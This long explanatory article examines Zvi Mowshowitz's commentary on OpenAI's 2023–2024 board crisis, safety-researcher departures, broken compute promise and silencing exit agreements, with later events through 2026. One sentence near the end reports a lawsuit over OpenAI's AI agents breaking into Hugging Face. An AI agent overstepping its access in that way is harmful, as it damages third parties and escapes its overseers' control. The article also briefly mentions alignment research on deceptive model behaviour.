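# Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI's safety departures and the company's reassurances, 2023–2025

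## Mowshowitz's posts and the OpenAI events behind them

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer on artificial intelligence. In May and June 2024 he published four long posts about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Several of its safety researchers had just left, and a journalist had revealed the contracts that kept former staff from criticising it. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's safety culture (how far its habits, incentives and use of resources put safety ahead of competing aims) had broken down, and that nobody should take its chief executive, Sam Altman, at his word. The posts continued a series he began in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and agreed within five days to take him back.

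### A commentator on AI

Mowshowitz came to AI from other fields. He took a mathematics degree at Columbia University, won professional tournaments in the card game Magic: The Gathering, worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran a medical research company that closed in 2015. He publishes his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, on Substack and cross-posts to LessWrong, a discussion site where people worried about advanced AI gathered long before ChatGPT. He says he usually writes five posts a week, one of them a long round-up of AI news. *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, called him "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". The host is friendly to Mowshowitz, who was making his eleventh appearance on the show, but the phrase describes his role well enough.

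Mowshowitz worries most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. OpenAI's stated mission is to build it safely. He thinks nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of getting such a system to do what people want. If developers do not make a serious effort, he sees a good chance that things go very badly, which could include human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future.

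Mowshowitz does not claim to know when AI might threaten human existence. In May 2024 he told The Cognitive Revolution, in *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, that the next big model, GPT-5, would probably pose no such threat. But he put only one "nine" on that, or roughly 90 per cent, and thought anyone who offered more than two nines (99 per cent) was crazy. He compared AI to industries in which safety work can make up most of the cost of development. His posts about OpenAI are heated largely because he holds the company to a standard closer to that for a nuclear plant than for a software firm.

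A Mowshowitz post on a news event combines public statements, press reports and dozens of social media reactions, many quoted in full, with his own judgments in between. In *OpenAI: Exodus*, the first of the four posts, he reproduced the departure announcements, management's reply and long extracts from the reporting. He also quoted people who were glad to see the safety researchers go. He gives his overall judgment only near the end.

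Mowshowitz considers himself a journalist, though his rules differ from a newspaper's. He lets sources go off the record after they have spoken. He trims and reformats quotations, usually without marking the change, and tells readers to check the original where it matters. He also warns that he cannot fact-check everything at the speed he works. The first version of *Exodus* listed the researcher Miles Brundage, who was still at OpenAI, among those who had left, and Mowshowitz had to correct it.

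Mowshowitz did a little reporting of his own in these weeks, asking around about how common OpenAI's contract terms were and speaking to someone who drafts such agreements for a living. But most of the new facts in his posts came from other people, above all Kelsey Piper of Vox, who obtained OpenAI's exit documents. His account of what those documents contained therefore doesn't independently confirm hers. He contributed the inferences he drew from her reporting.

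### The board, the Superalignment team and November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When its founders concluded that they needed far more money than they could raise that way, they added a for-profit business and left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and OpenAI warned investors that it had no obligation to turn a profit. The directors could also halt the company's work on AGI. In *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a journalist at Platformer recalled asking one of them, Helen Toner, less than two months before the crisis whether she would really use that power. Mowshowitz thought the board was weaker than it looked on paper, since its only real powers were to hire or fire the chief executive and to choose its own successors.

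In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI smarter than people. The standard method for making a chatbot behave is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. This depends on the raters telling good answers from bad ones, which they might not be able to do reliably with a system much more capable than themselves. The team gave itself four years to find a better method, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time. The team had about 20 people at the end of 2023.

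Mowshowitz did not think the team's first ideas would work. He had once tried to talk Leike out of some of them, and blamed his failure partly on his own lack of technical training. He was hopeful because he expected Sutskever and Leike to run the experiments, see the ideas fail and try others. His alarm when they left therefore did not depend on believing they were close to a solution.

The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. It had six members at the time: Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman, Sutskever, and three outside directors (Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call without Brockman, and gave Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, one minute's warning. They said in their announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave almost no further explanation.

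In *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, Mowshowitz counted 505 of 770 employees behind a letter that told the directors to resign and threatened a mass move to Microsoft. LegalTech News, in *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), put the eventual share of employees in revolt at over 90 per cent. Sutskever signed the letter and said that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Leike also called on the board to resign, so safety researchers were not all against Altman from the start. On the night of 21 November, the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

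Mowshowitz's view of the firing hardened within days. On 20 November he saw "no villains", only people under great stress and a board that had massively botched whatever it was trying to do. Two days later, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, he called it a fight for control that Altman had started by using a quarrel over an academic paper to try to push Toner off the board. (The paper was about costly signals, acts that are informative because they require a sacrifice from the person who does them. Mowshowitz used the same idea when researchers began to resign.) For Mowshowitz, the offence was deceiving directors in order to change who sat on the board. He did not present the firing as a dispute over a particular safety decision, and Emmett Shear, whom the board had brought in as interim chief executive, had said that it was not one.

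In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, Mowshowitz judged that the investigation was probably not real. He relied heavily on one person familiar with it, who had told the *Washington Post* that the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. This is a fair reason to doubt how much the investigators heard, but weak evidence that the whole investigation was a sham. WilmerHale also found that the board's announcement had accurately described its reasons, so the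 charge about Altman's candour was neither proved nor withdrawn.

In a later post, *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux*, Mowshowitz wrote that he still believed Altman's conduct had justified his firing. He returned to the story in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* in November 2025, when new details of Sutskever's complaints against Altman came out.

### From the resignations to the Right to Warn letter

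On 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving to work on a project of his own and spoke warmly of Altman and the company. Leike announced his departure in two words, "I resigned". The main events of the next three weeks, and Mowshowitz's posts about them, were as follows.

| Date (2024) | Event | Mowshowitz's post |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 May | Sutskever and Leike resign | *OpenAI: Exodus* (around 20 May) |
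| 17 May | Leike gives his reasons; news breaks that OpenAI has dissolved the Superalignment team; Piper reports on the exit agreements | *OpenAI: Exodus* |
| 18 May | Altman and Brockman reply to Leike; Altman apologises for the threat to leavers' equity | *OpenAI: Exodus* |
| 22–23 May | Piper publishes the documents; OpenAI begins releasing former employees from their promise not to criticise it | *OpenAI: Fallout* (28 May) |
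| 26 May | Toner and McCauley criticise Altman's leadership in *The Economist* | *OpenAI: Fallout* |
| 28 May | Toner gives her account of the firing on a podcast | *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (30 May) |
| Early June | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI had fired in April, tells his side on a podcast | *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* (mid-June) |
| 4 June | Current and former employees of AI companies publish the Right to Warn letter | *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* |

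For two or three days, outsiders had only a friendly farewell and a curt one to go on, and they speculated about the reasons, including that a contract was keeping both men quiet. Then, on the same day, Leike explained that he thought safety had lost out to products, and Piper's first article reported that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise not to criticise it. Mowshowitz wrote *Exodus* knowing both, and each affected how he interpreted the other. He published the post within days of Altman's apology, before Piper had published the documents.

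Mowshowitz became more critical as OpenAI's leaders replied. He called Altman's first response to Leike, a short message conceding that OpenAI had a lot more to do, "extremely graceful", and said that action now had to follow. He thought the longer statement from Altman and Brockman contained no new information. By the time of *Fallout*, he was writing that matters were worse than anyone had known, and he had added to his concerns a dispute over a ChatGPT voice that many listeners took for the actress Scarlett Johansson.

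The June post, *OpenAI #8*, is weaker in one respect, because its long section on Aschenbrenner's dismissal relies on a single interview with him. Mowshowitz acknowledged this and made his conclusions conditional on the account being true and complete. He also noted more than once that he had seen no denial from OpenAI, but employers often say nothing about why they dismissed someone, whatever the facts. The letter is firmer evidence. Its thirteen signatories, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees, asked AI companies to let staff speak about risks without fear of reprisal. Those who signed anonymously included all four who still worked at OpenAI.

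### What he had thought of Altman before

Two months before *Exodus*, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Board Expands* that "I too like Sam Altman". He admired Altman's writing and his medical and fusion ventures, credited him with engaging seriously with the risks of AI, and thought that he "strives for what he believes is good". He would have chosen Altman "in a heartbeat" over the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta or Mistral. Yet in the next paragraph he called political manoeuvring and deception Altman's strongest skills, and warned that "you cannot trust what this man tells you".

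A LessWrong commenter on *Fallout* quoted the compliments and asked for a retrospective on what had gone wrong in Mowshowitz's evaluation of Altman. Another reader replied with the warning that immediately followed the compliments. The commenter conceded the point but said the earlier posts had still been more positive.

The commenter is partly right. Mowshowitz had believed since November 2023 that Altman misled directors, and that opinion hardly changed, but he came to give it more weight. In March 2024 he weighed his distrust against Altman's good intentions and the faults of rival chief executives, and still favoured Altman. By the end of May he was advising people not to work at OpenAI and saying that the new board could reasonably fire Altman again. His earlier warmth makes it hard to attribute the 2024 posts to personal dislike. But he had concluded that Altman was not candid six months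 before the apology of 18 May, so he was unlikely to read an ambiguous statement charitably.

Mowshowitz drew three separate inferences in those weeks, and any of them could be right even if the others are wrong. He took the departure of so many safety researchers, despite what they gave up by leaving, as a sign that OpenAI's safety culture had failed. He concluded from the exit agreements that former employees had been withholding criticism, so their earlier silence could no longer count in the company's favour. And when Altman apologised and said he had not known that OpenAI was threatening to cancel equity departing employees had already earned, Mowshowitz inferred that Altman was lying.

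## What the departures showed about OpenAI's safety work

Mowshowitz's case that OpenAI's safety culture had failed is a chain of claims:

1. Leaving OpenAI costs a researcher a great deal, so a resignation is stronger evidence than a complaint.
2. An unusual number of its safety staff had left, including the most senior.
3. Leike, who knew the work better than any outsider, said that the company had neglected safety.
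4. OpenAI had broken a public promise to give his team computing power.
5. The best explanation is that the company had turned against safety work in general.

The count of departures is the weakest part of this, although it gave *Exodus* its title. The broken promise is the strongest.

### Counting the departures

Mowshowitz wrote that he was reacting mostly to "the costly signal of leaving OpenAI", and less to the cryptic farewells. Leike called stepping away one of the hardest things he had ever done. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who refused to sign the exit agreement, risked equity that made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth. People do not do such things lightly, but outsiders can infer little about their reasons from a resignation alone. One sceptic argued that anybody who thought OpenAI was about to destroy humanity would have broken a contract to say so. Mowshowitz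 accepted that this counted against a specific, imminent danger, but he worried that OpenAI would handle AGI badly at some unknown later date.

He listed seven safety researchers who had left within six months: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders, Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe. He thought this was "rather a lot" against a Superalignment team of about 20, but his posts place only four of the seven on that team (Sutskever, Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner). OpenAI had also fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, so their departures don't show that they were willing to give up their jobs. That leaves three resignations from the team, though two of the three were its leaders. The team was not emptying out, since Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, put it at about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it.

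A better count came in August, when Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Both numbers describe the same group, and a loss of nearly half within months is hard to explain as ordinary turnover. The count is still an estimate from someone who had quit in protest. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone's reasons, and that some former Superalignment researchers were doing similar work on other teams. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit.

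Mowshowitz also asked three chatbots to rank the ten past or present employees who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on the safety of future, highly capable systems.

| Chatbot | Listed people still at OpenAI in May 2024 | Listed people who had left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Alec Radford, Miles Brundage | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | Miles Brundage, Sam Altman | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini Advanced | Jeff Wu, John Schulman, Alec Radford | 7 of 10 |

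Mowshowitz concluded that over 70 per cent of those listed had left, including everyone in the top five of each list, and wrote that "Over 70% of the time is enemy action." His percentage is right whether one counts places on the lists (23 of 30) or, because the lists overlap, different people (12 of 17).

This is still weak evidence. He had asked for past employees as well as current ones, so the lists cover more than eight years. Some of the people on them, such as Dario Amodei, had left in 2020 to found the rival company Anthropic. A firm that loses 15 per cent of its staff every year through ordinary turnover keeps only about 27 per cent of its first recruits after eight years. Mowshowitz did not compare the departures with the normal rate at other AI companies or on OpenAI's own product teams. The chatbots probably also favoured famous people, which would over-represent those who became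 famous by leaving to found a rival company. By the end of 2024 four of the five who had stayed were gone too, including Radford, who is known for building the GPT models and not for safety work.

Who left OpenAI is more informative than what percentage left. The company lost senior safety people in two waves, first Amodei and his colleagues in 2020 and later Sutskever and Leike, and some people in each wave had fallen out with Altman.

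### Leike's statement and the promised computing power

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models. He listed areas well beyond his own team's research, including security, monitoring, resistance to deliberate attack, and effects on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Over the years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

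Leike's criticism is the best first-hand testimony from 2024. He had run the work, and he criticised OpenAI under his own name before it began releasing former staff from their promises not to do so. But he had also lost an argument over resources, and managers who lose such arguments usually think their own area is underfunded. Mowshowitz went further, calling the culture "toxic" and unwilling to take safety seriously, whereas Leike had ended by telling his former colleagues that he believed they could change it.

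The compute promise is easier to test because OpenAI made it publicly and gave a figure, "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team, and all said it never received close to that amount. The team drew on the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

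The wording of the promise gave OpenAI some flexibility. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team little compute in the first year without breaking the promise. But it dissolved the team after ten months, before any later year in which it could make up the difference. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that the 20 per cent was for safety work across the whole company, whereas the 2023 announcement had tied the compute to the problem of controlling AI smarter than people.

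In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* reported the size of the shortfall, in a passage that Mowshowitz quoted at length in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, and a researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The article notes a denial by OpenAI after the claim that the company kept its better hardware for profitable work, but it is unclear whether the denial also covers the 1–2 per cent figure.

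The two percentages also have different bases, because the promise was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 and the finding is a share of its compute while the team existed. The total would have had to grow tenfold for 2 per cent of the later figure to equal 20 per cent of the earlier one. To match the lenient reading of 5 per cent a year, it would have had to grow two and a half times, which is not absurd for OpenAI in that period. The refusals and Murati's remark are therefore better evidence of a broken promise than the percentages. Kahn's anonymous sources may overlap with *The New Yorker*'s, but Leike and Aschenbrenner have spoken about the promise on the record. Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", and Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had used the commitment to recruit people and then broken it.

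Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the board fired Altman in November 2023, but another said it had plagued the team from the start. If the dissenter is right, OpenAI never gave the team enough resources, rather than turning against it later. Murati's remark also suggests this. By 2026 Mowshowitz had come to a similar view, and he headed his comments on the passage "Superalignment Was Always Fake".

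### The reply from Altman and Brockman

In their longer reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made three points about the company's record and plans:

- OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called early for international governance, and helped to pioneer ways of testing models for catastrophic dangers.
- It had laid the foundations for releasing more capable systems safely. Here they cited the work done before the release of GPT-4 and the monitoring of abuse since then.
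- The future would be harder than the past, and safety work had to rise with the stakes of each new model. They pointed to the Preparedness Framework, a policy OpenAI had adopted in 2023 for this purpose.

They also described systems that would use tools and act on people's behalf, which would need "an enormous amount of foundational work". They were not sure when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releasing these systems, and said it was fine if that delayed releases. They promised rigorous testing, world-class security, continued research on "different timescales" and cooperation with governments. They wrote that nobody had a proven playbook for AGI, and that experience with real systems would help them decide how to proceed.

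Mowshowitz thought the statement said nothing new, and he tested this half-seriously by asking GPT-4o which items in it had not been public before. He checked each one and found that none was new. He also saw no answer to Leike's concerns, and he was right, because the statement doesn't mention the team's compute or its dissolution, the points on which Leike had given outsiders something to check. But Kahn noticed that the statement did contain a choice of method. OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was building, and less on theories about controlling later ones. A company could make that choice in good faith, and it would explain the end of the Superalignment team even if OpenAI had no general hostility to safety.

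### Aschenbrenner's firing

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account bears on how OpenAI treated staff who complained. In his June 2024 podcast interview, he said he had written a memo warning that the company was not protecting its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and algorithms from foreign spies, especially China's. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to the board. He said the human resources department then gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before OpenAI fired him, it questioned him about his views on safety and the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company.

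OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He had shared a planning document with outside researchers, and OpenAI objected to a line about preparing for AGI in 2027 or 2028. He answered that he had removed the confidential parts and that the timetable was already public. He also said OpenAI had told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo.

Mowshowitz had seen no denial when he wrote up this one-sided account, but OpenAI partly denied it within weeks. In a statement quoted in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the company thanked Aschenbrenner for his concerns and said that "this did not lead to his separation". CryptoSlate published more of the company's response, from spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois, who disagreed with Aschenbrenner's description of OpenAI's security and said that the company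 had dealt with the hack described in the press and told its board about it before he joined. In the published quotations, she did not address the remarks he attributed to human resources.

The two sides contradict each other about the reason for the firing, and outsiders have no document that would settle the question. Mowshowitz still thought it highly plausible that the affair helped drive out Leike and Sutskever. Leike's statement does not mention it.

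### Other explanations

Sutskever's departure is the hardest to count as a protest. He had voted to fire Altman, and according to Kahn he never came back to work after Altman's return. In October 2025 testimony reported in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, he said he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company. Investors had by then valued that company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion, so he gave up less by leaving than most people would have. He also described his doubts about Altman in that testimony, so he may have left for both reasons.

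The board fight may also explain some of the team's trouble. Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever had the standing inside OpenAI to get the team more compute. Mowshowitz admitted that the exits of Sutskever and Leike, taken alone, might be personal fallout from November, or Sutskever leaving for a new project and taking Leike along. (Leike went to Anthropic.) He rejected these explanations because of the larger pattern, so his argument depends on a count of departures that turned out to be weak. Leike's statement and the compute refusals are stronger support for it because they do not depend on how many people left.

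Other critics thought the research itself had little value. Colin Fraser, a sceptic about advanced AI whom Mowshowitz quoted, said that OpenAI lacked the resources for basic research into "ill-defined science fiction scenarios" and wanted a figurehead who would not ask for a billion dollars. Mowshowitz found it implausible that a company able to raise so much capital lacked resources, and thought a clash of cultures was a better explanation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that nobody yet had even a rough idea of how to build a machine cleverer than a cat, and was not surprised that colleagues had sidelined the team. His comparison has aged badly, since by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in other companies' software. Neither critic denied that OpenAI had pushed this work aside, and both thought it was right to do so.

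After Murati, McGrew and the research executive Barret Zoph all resigned in one week in September 2024, the AI policy writer Dean Ball complained that the safety community "cynically seizes the narrative" whenever there is drama at OpenAI. In Hyperdimensional's *The OpenAI Pastiche Edition*, he quoted Mowshowitz, who had called that week's news "the strongest closing argument I can imagine" for SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models. Ball granted that Mowshowitz had not tied the resignations to OpenAI's plan to become a more ordinary for-profit company, and he thought Murati's sudden exit did point to some drama. But he argued that executives leave technology firms all the time, and that these three might have been tired, or less interested in a company whose remaining problems were mostly engineering and deal-making.

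Ball's warning applies especially well to these three. Kahn's sources connected two of the executives, Murati and McGrew, with refusing compute to the Superalignment team, so it would be odd to say the same neglect drove them out. However, Ball's advice to judge companies by their actions does not help OpenAI on the compute promise.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI, wrote about the company in his July 2025 essay *Reflections on OpenAI*. He had spent just over a year there while the staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000, according to Willison (2025) in a piece with the same title. French-Owen wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading Mowshowitz or LessWrong. He saw many people working on it, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and attempts to trick a model with hidden instructions. Fewer worked on AI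 that seeks power or rapidly improves itself, and OpenAI published little of what they did. His account contradicts the view that OpenAI did no safety work, but partly supports Mowshowitz on the risks he cares about most. French-Owen arrived too late to compare the company before and after the team's dissolution.

### Who left afterwards

John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the AGI safety work from Leike in May 2024, without a dedicated team, and left for Anthropic less than three months later, in August. He said that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and hands-on research, and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI. He may have been saying this to be polite, but by his own account he did not leave in protest.

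Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and the company broke up his AGI Readiness team. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left that November, later said that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no lab had a solution to alignment. Both men were criticising the whole industry, but in 2026 Mowshowitz listed the end of Brundage's team among the signs that OpenAI had given up on safety.

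In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Adler and Kokotajlo, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that taking control away from the nonprofit would violate the company's mission. The brief was about who governs OpenAI and adds little about the daily treatment of safety researchers. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team from 2021 until its end, addressed that more directly when she testified at the trial. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reported that the court heard that the push to get products to market had compromised OpenAI's commitment to safety, and that Campbell recalled a company much more focused on research when she joined. Leike, who worked on a different team, had made a similar complaint.

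Safety staff continued to leave OpenAI in 2026. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety with research. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI defended the decision when the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests first.

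An open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, complicates Mowshowitz's account. They said that until the week they were fired, they could disagree openly and raise safety concerns, and that OpenAI encouraged them to consult outside experts. They feared that their dismissal had frightened their colleagues out of doing so. Having just lost their jobs, they had little reason to flatter OpenAI. If they are right, at least part of the company's safety culture still worked more than two years after *Exodus*, or had recovered by then.

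### Alignment work in 2026

When *The New Yorker*'s reporters asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon objected. He wrote that he was on the alignment team and that it was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". He said that when the company dissolved a team, this usually had more to do with the people than with the work. Asked whether colleagues still worked on existential risks under another name, he said they did so as much as the original Superalignment team had, by looking for deceptive behaviour, training models to confess to misconduct, and supervising their written reasoning.

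Mowshowitz granted that OpenAI did "a bunch of alignment work" and that it was good and worth doing. He classed most of it as "mundane alignment", which improves present and near-future systems in the hope that the methods will carry over to much more capable ones. He had never thought this would work for controlling AI smarter than people. He still held that OpenAI had no serious strategy for doing so, had not kept its commitments, and spent less on alignment than even its commercial interests called for. Roon gave no figures for the team's size or compute, so outsiders cannot check his account. But Mowshowitz's claim in 2026 is narrower than the one in *Exodus*, because it no longer depends on OpenAI being hostile to safety work in general, only on its doing too little of the kind he thinks decisive.

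In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Altman and Brockman had said they would accept this sort of delay. Two months later, California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI*.

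## How the exit agreements kept former employees silent

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), which gave the holder a claim on the company's future profits. Many employees received more in units than in salary. They earned the units over time and assumed that the ones already earned, or "vested", were safe. Technology companies normally take back unvested equity when somebody leaves, but OpenAI's contracts also put vested units at risk.

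### From the joining papers to the exit

The papers that new employees signed required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days, or OpenAI would cancel all their units. Lawyers commonly use the term for a document in which people give up legal claims against each other, and nobody at OpenAI whom Kelsey Piper interviewed had thought much about the clause. Mowshowitz pointed out another clause in the same papers that let OpenAI cancel the vested units of anyone it removed for "cause".

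The release that OpenAI presented at the exit went far beyond a waiver of claims. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, collected its main terms:

- The leaver could not disparage OpenAI to anybody in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This promise had no end date.
- The leaver could not interfere with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others.
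- The leaver had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever".
- Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer.

The ban on disparagement covered opinions based on public information. Piper thought a former employee might break it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor. That seems unlikely, since a private remark is hardly calculated to harm a company's reputation, but few people would want to risk unlimited damages to find out. Readers also disagreed about the non-interference clause. The LessWrong post treated it as a ban on almost anything that could hurt OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed an exit agreement, thought it only stopped people from stealing business relationships.

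Piper reported in her first article, in a passage Willison reproduced, that former employees who signed the agreement could still lose their vested equity if they later broke it.

In two cases Piper described in her second Vox article, departing employees had seven days to sign the exit documents, although the joining papers allowed 60. When one person asked for another week, an OpenAI representative repeated the deadline. When another asked for two more weeks, the representative warned that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and said the company was "just doing things by the book". Even the contract drafter who had contacted Mowshowitz to defend OpenAI's practice as mostly standard thought seven days was highly unusual, because it left so little time to consult a lawyer.

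### Control over sales

Holders of PPUs had to wait for a tender offer to sell them, because they could not sell them on a stock exchange. In a tender offer, the company arranges for investors to buy units from staff. The documents of the holding company that managed the equity gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part.

Vox reported that when one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers. These dropped the threat to cancel his units but warned that he could not sell them in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned the units, but he could not have turned them into cash while OpenAI remained private unless it began paying out profits. Mowshowitz expected no such payments for years, and probably none ever.

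OpenAI also claimed the right to buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "Fair Market Value", under a clause quoted in CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Former employees had reported this value as $0 to the tax authorities each time they received units, and they asked whether OpenAI could take their equity for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never required anyone to sell at $0. A claim only on future profits can be worth nothing when granted and a great deal a few years later, which makes the $0 figure less suspicious. But OpenAI had not explained when it might force a sale, and a former employee who asked in late May 2024 still had no answer in June.

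### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. He understood from the exit papers and OpenAI's messages that he would lose his vested equity, which was most of his family's wealth, unless he signed within 60 days. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company mattered more, although he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

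Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI but not to reveal what he had seen there, because he was still bound by the promise to protect confidential information that he had made when he joined. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represents him without charge, later wrote that OpenAI had restored his equity, but Kokotajlo could not have known when he refused that he would keep it.

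Altman said in his apology that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that can be true even if the threat to do so worked very well. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. If everyone signs, the company never has to cancel any equity, so outsiders cannot tell from the lack of cancellations what it would have done to someone who refused. OpenAI could also have excluded someone from every tender offer without making Altman's statement false.

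Not quite everyone signed. According to the post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger had either declined or never received the offer. Leopold Aschenbrenner also refused, giving up close to $1 million in equity. OpenAI had fired him just before the equity vested, so it was offering him something he did not yet own, which is closer to an ordinary severance deal. The post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, based on a list of former staff rather than a count of signatures.

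### What the silence could show

Mowshowitz stopped counting former employees' silence in OpenAI's favour, for a reason that invented figures can illustrate. Suppose ten people leave a company with serious problems, and each has a 30 per cent chance of criticising it in public. The chance that all ten stay quiet is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If people who leave a company without problems always stay quiet, the silence of all ten favours the view that all is well by about 35 to 1. Now suppose a contract cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2 per cent. All ten will then stay quiet about 82 per cent of the time even if the company has serious problems, so their silence favours that view by only 1.2 to 1.

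The secrecy clause made matters worse because outsiders who did not know about the contract would keep treating silence as reassuring. Former employees could also praise OpenAI freely, so the public heard a biased selection of their opinions. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz paraphrased, thought strict secrecy about the technology was wise for a company building AGI, but he objected to letting people praise the company while forbidding criticism.

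By this reasoning, former employees' silence is not evidence for or against OpenAI, because people with no complaints were just as quiet as people with serious ones. Mowshowitz went further when he wrote that the practice "forces us to assume the worst" and asked what the company was so keen to hide. OpenAI had used agreements of this kind since at least 2017, when it was still a nonprofit with no equity it could threaten to take away. That looks more like a habit of controlling its reputation than an effort to cover up a particular problem. Mowshowitz still made an exception for an imminent catastrophe, which he thought people would probably have broken their agreements to reveal.

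Mowshowitz had some direct evidence that people were holding back, since a few former employees had said anonymously that they would have raised concerns had they not been afraid. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounted that once Kokotajlo and others could speak, they accused OpenAI of putting profit and growth first, "recklessly racing" towards AGI and using hardball tactics to silence staff. These are serious charges about priorities, but they do not disclose a specific hidden danger, perhaps partly because of confidentiality.

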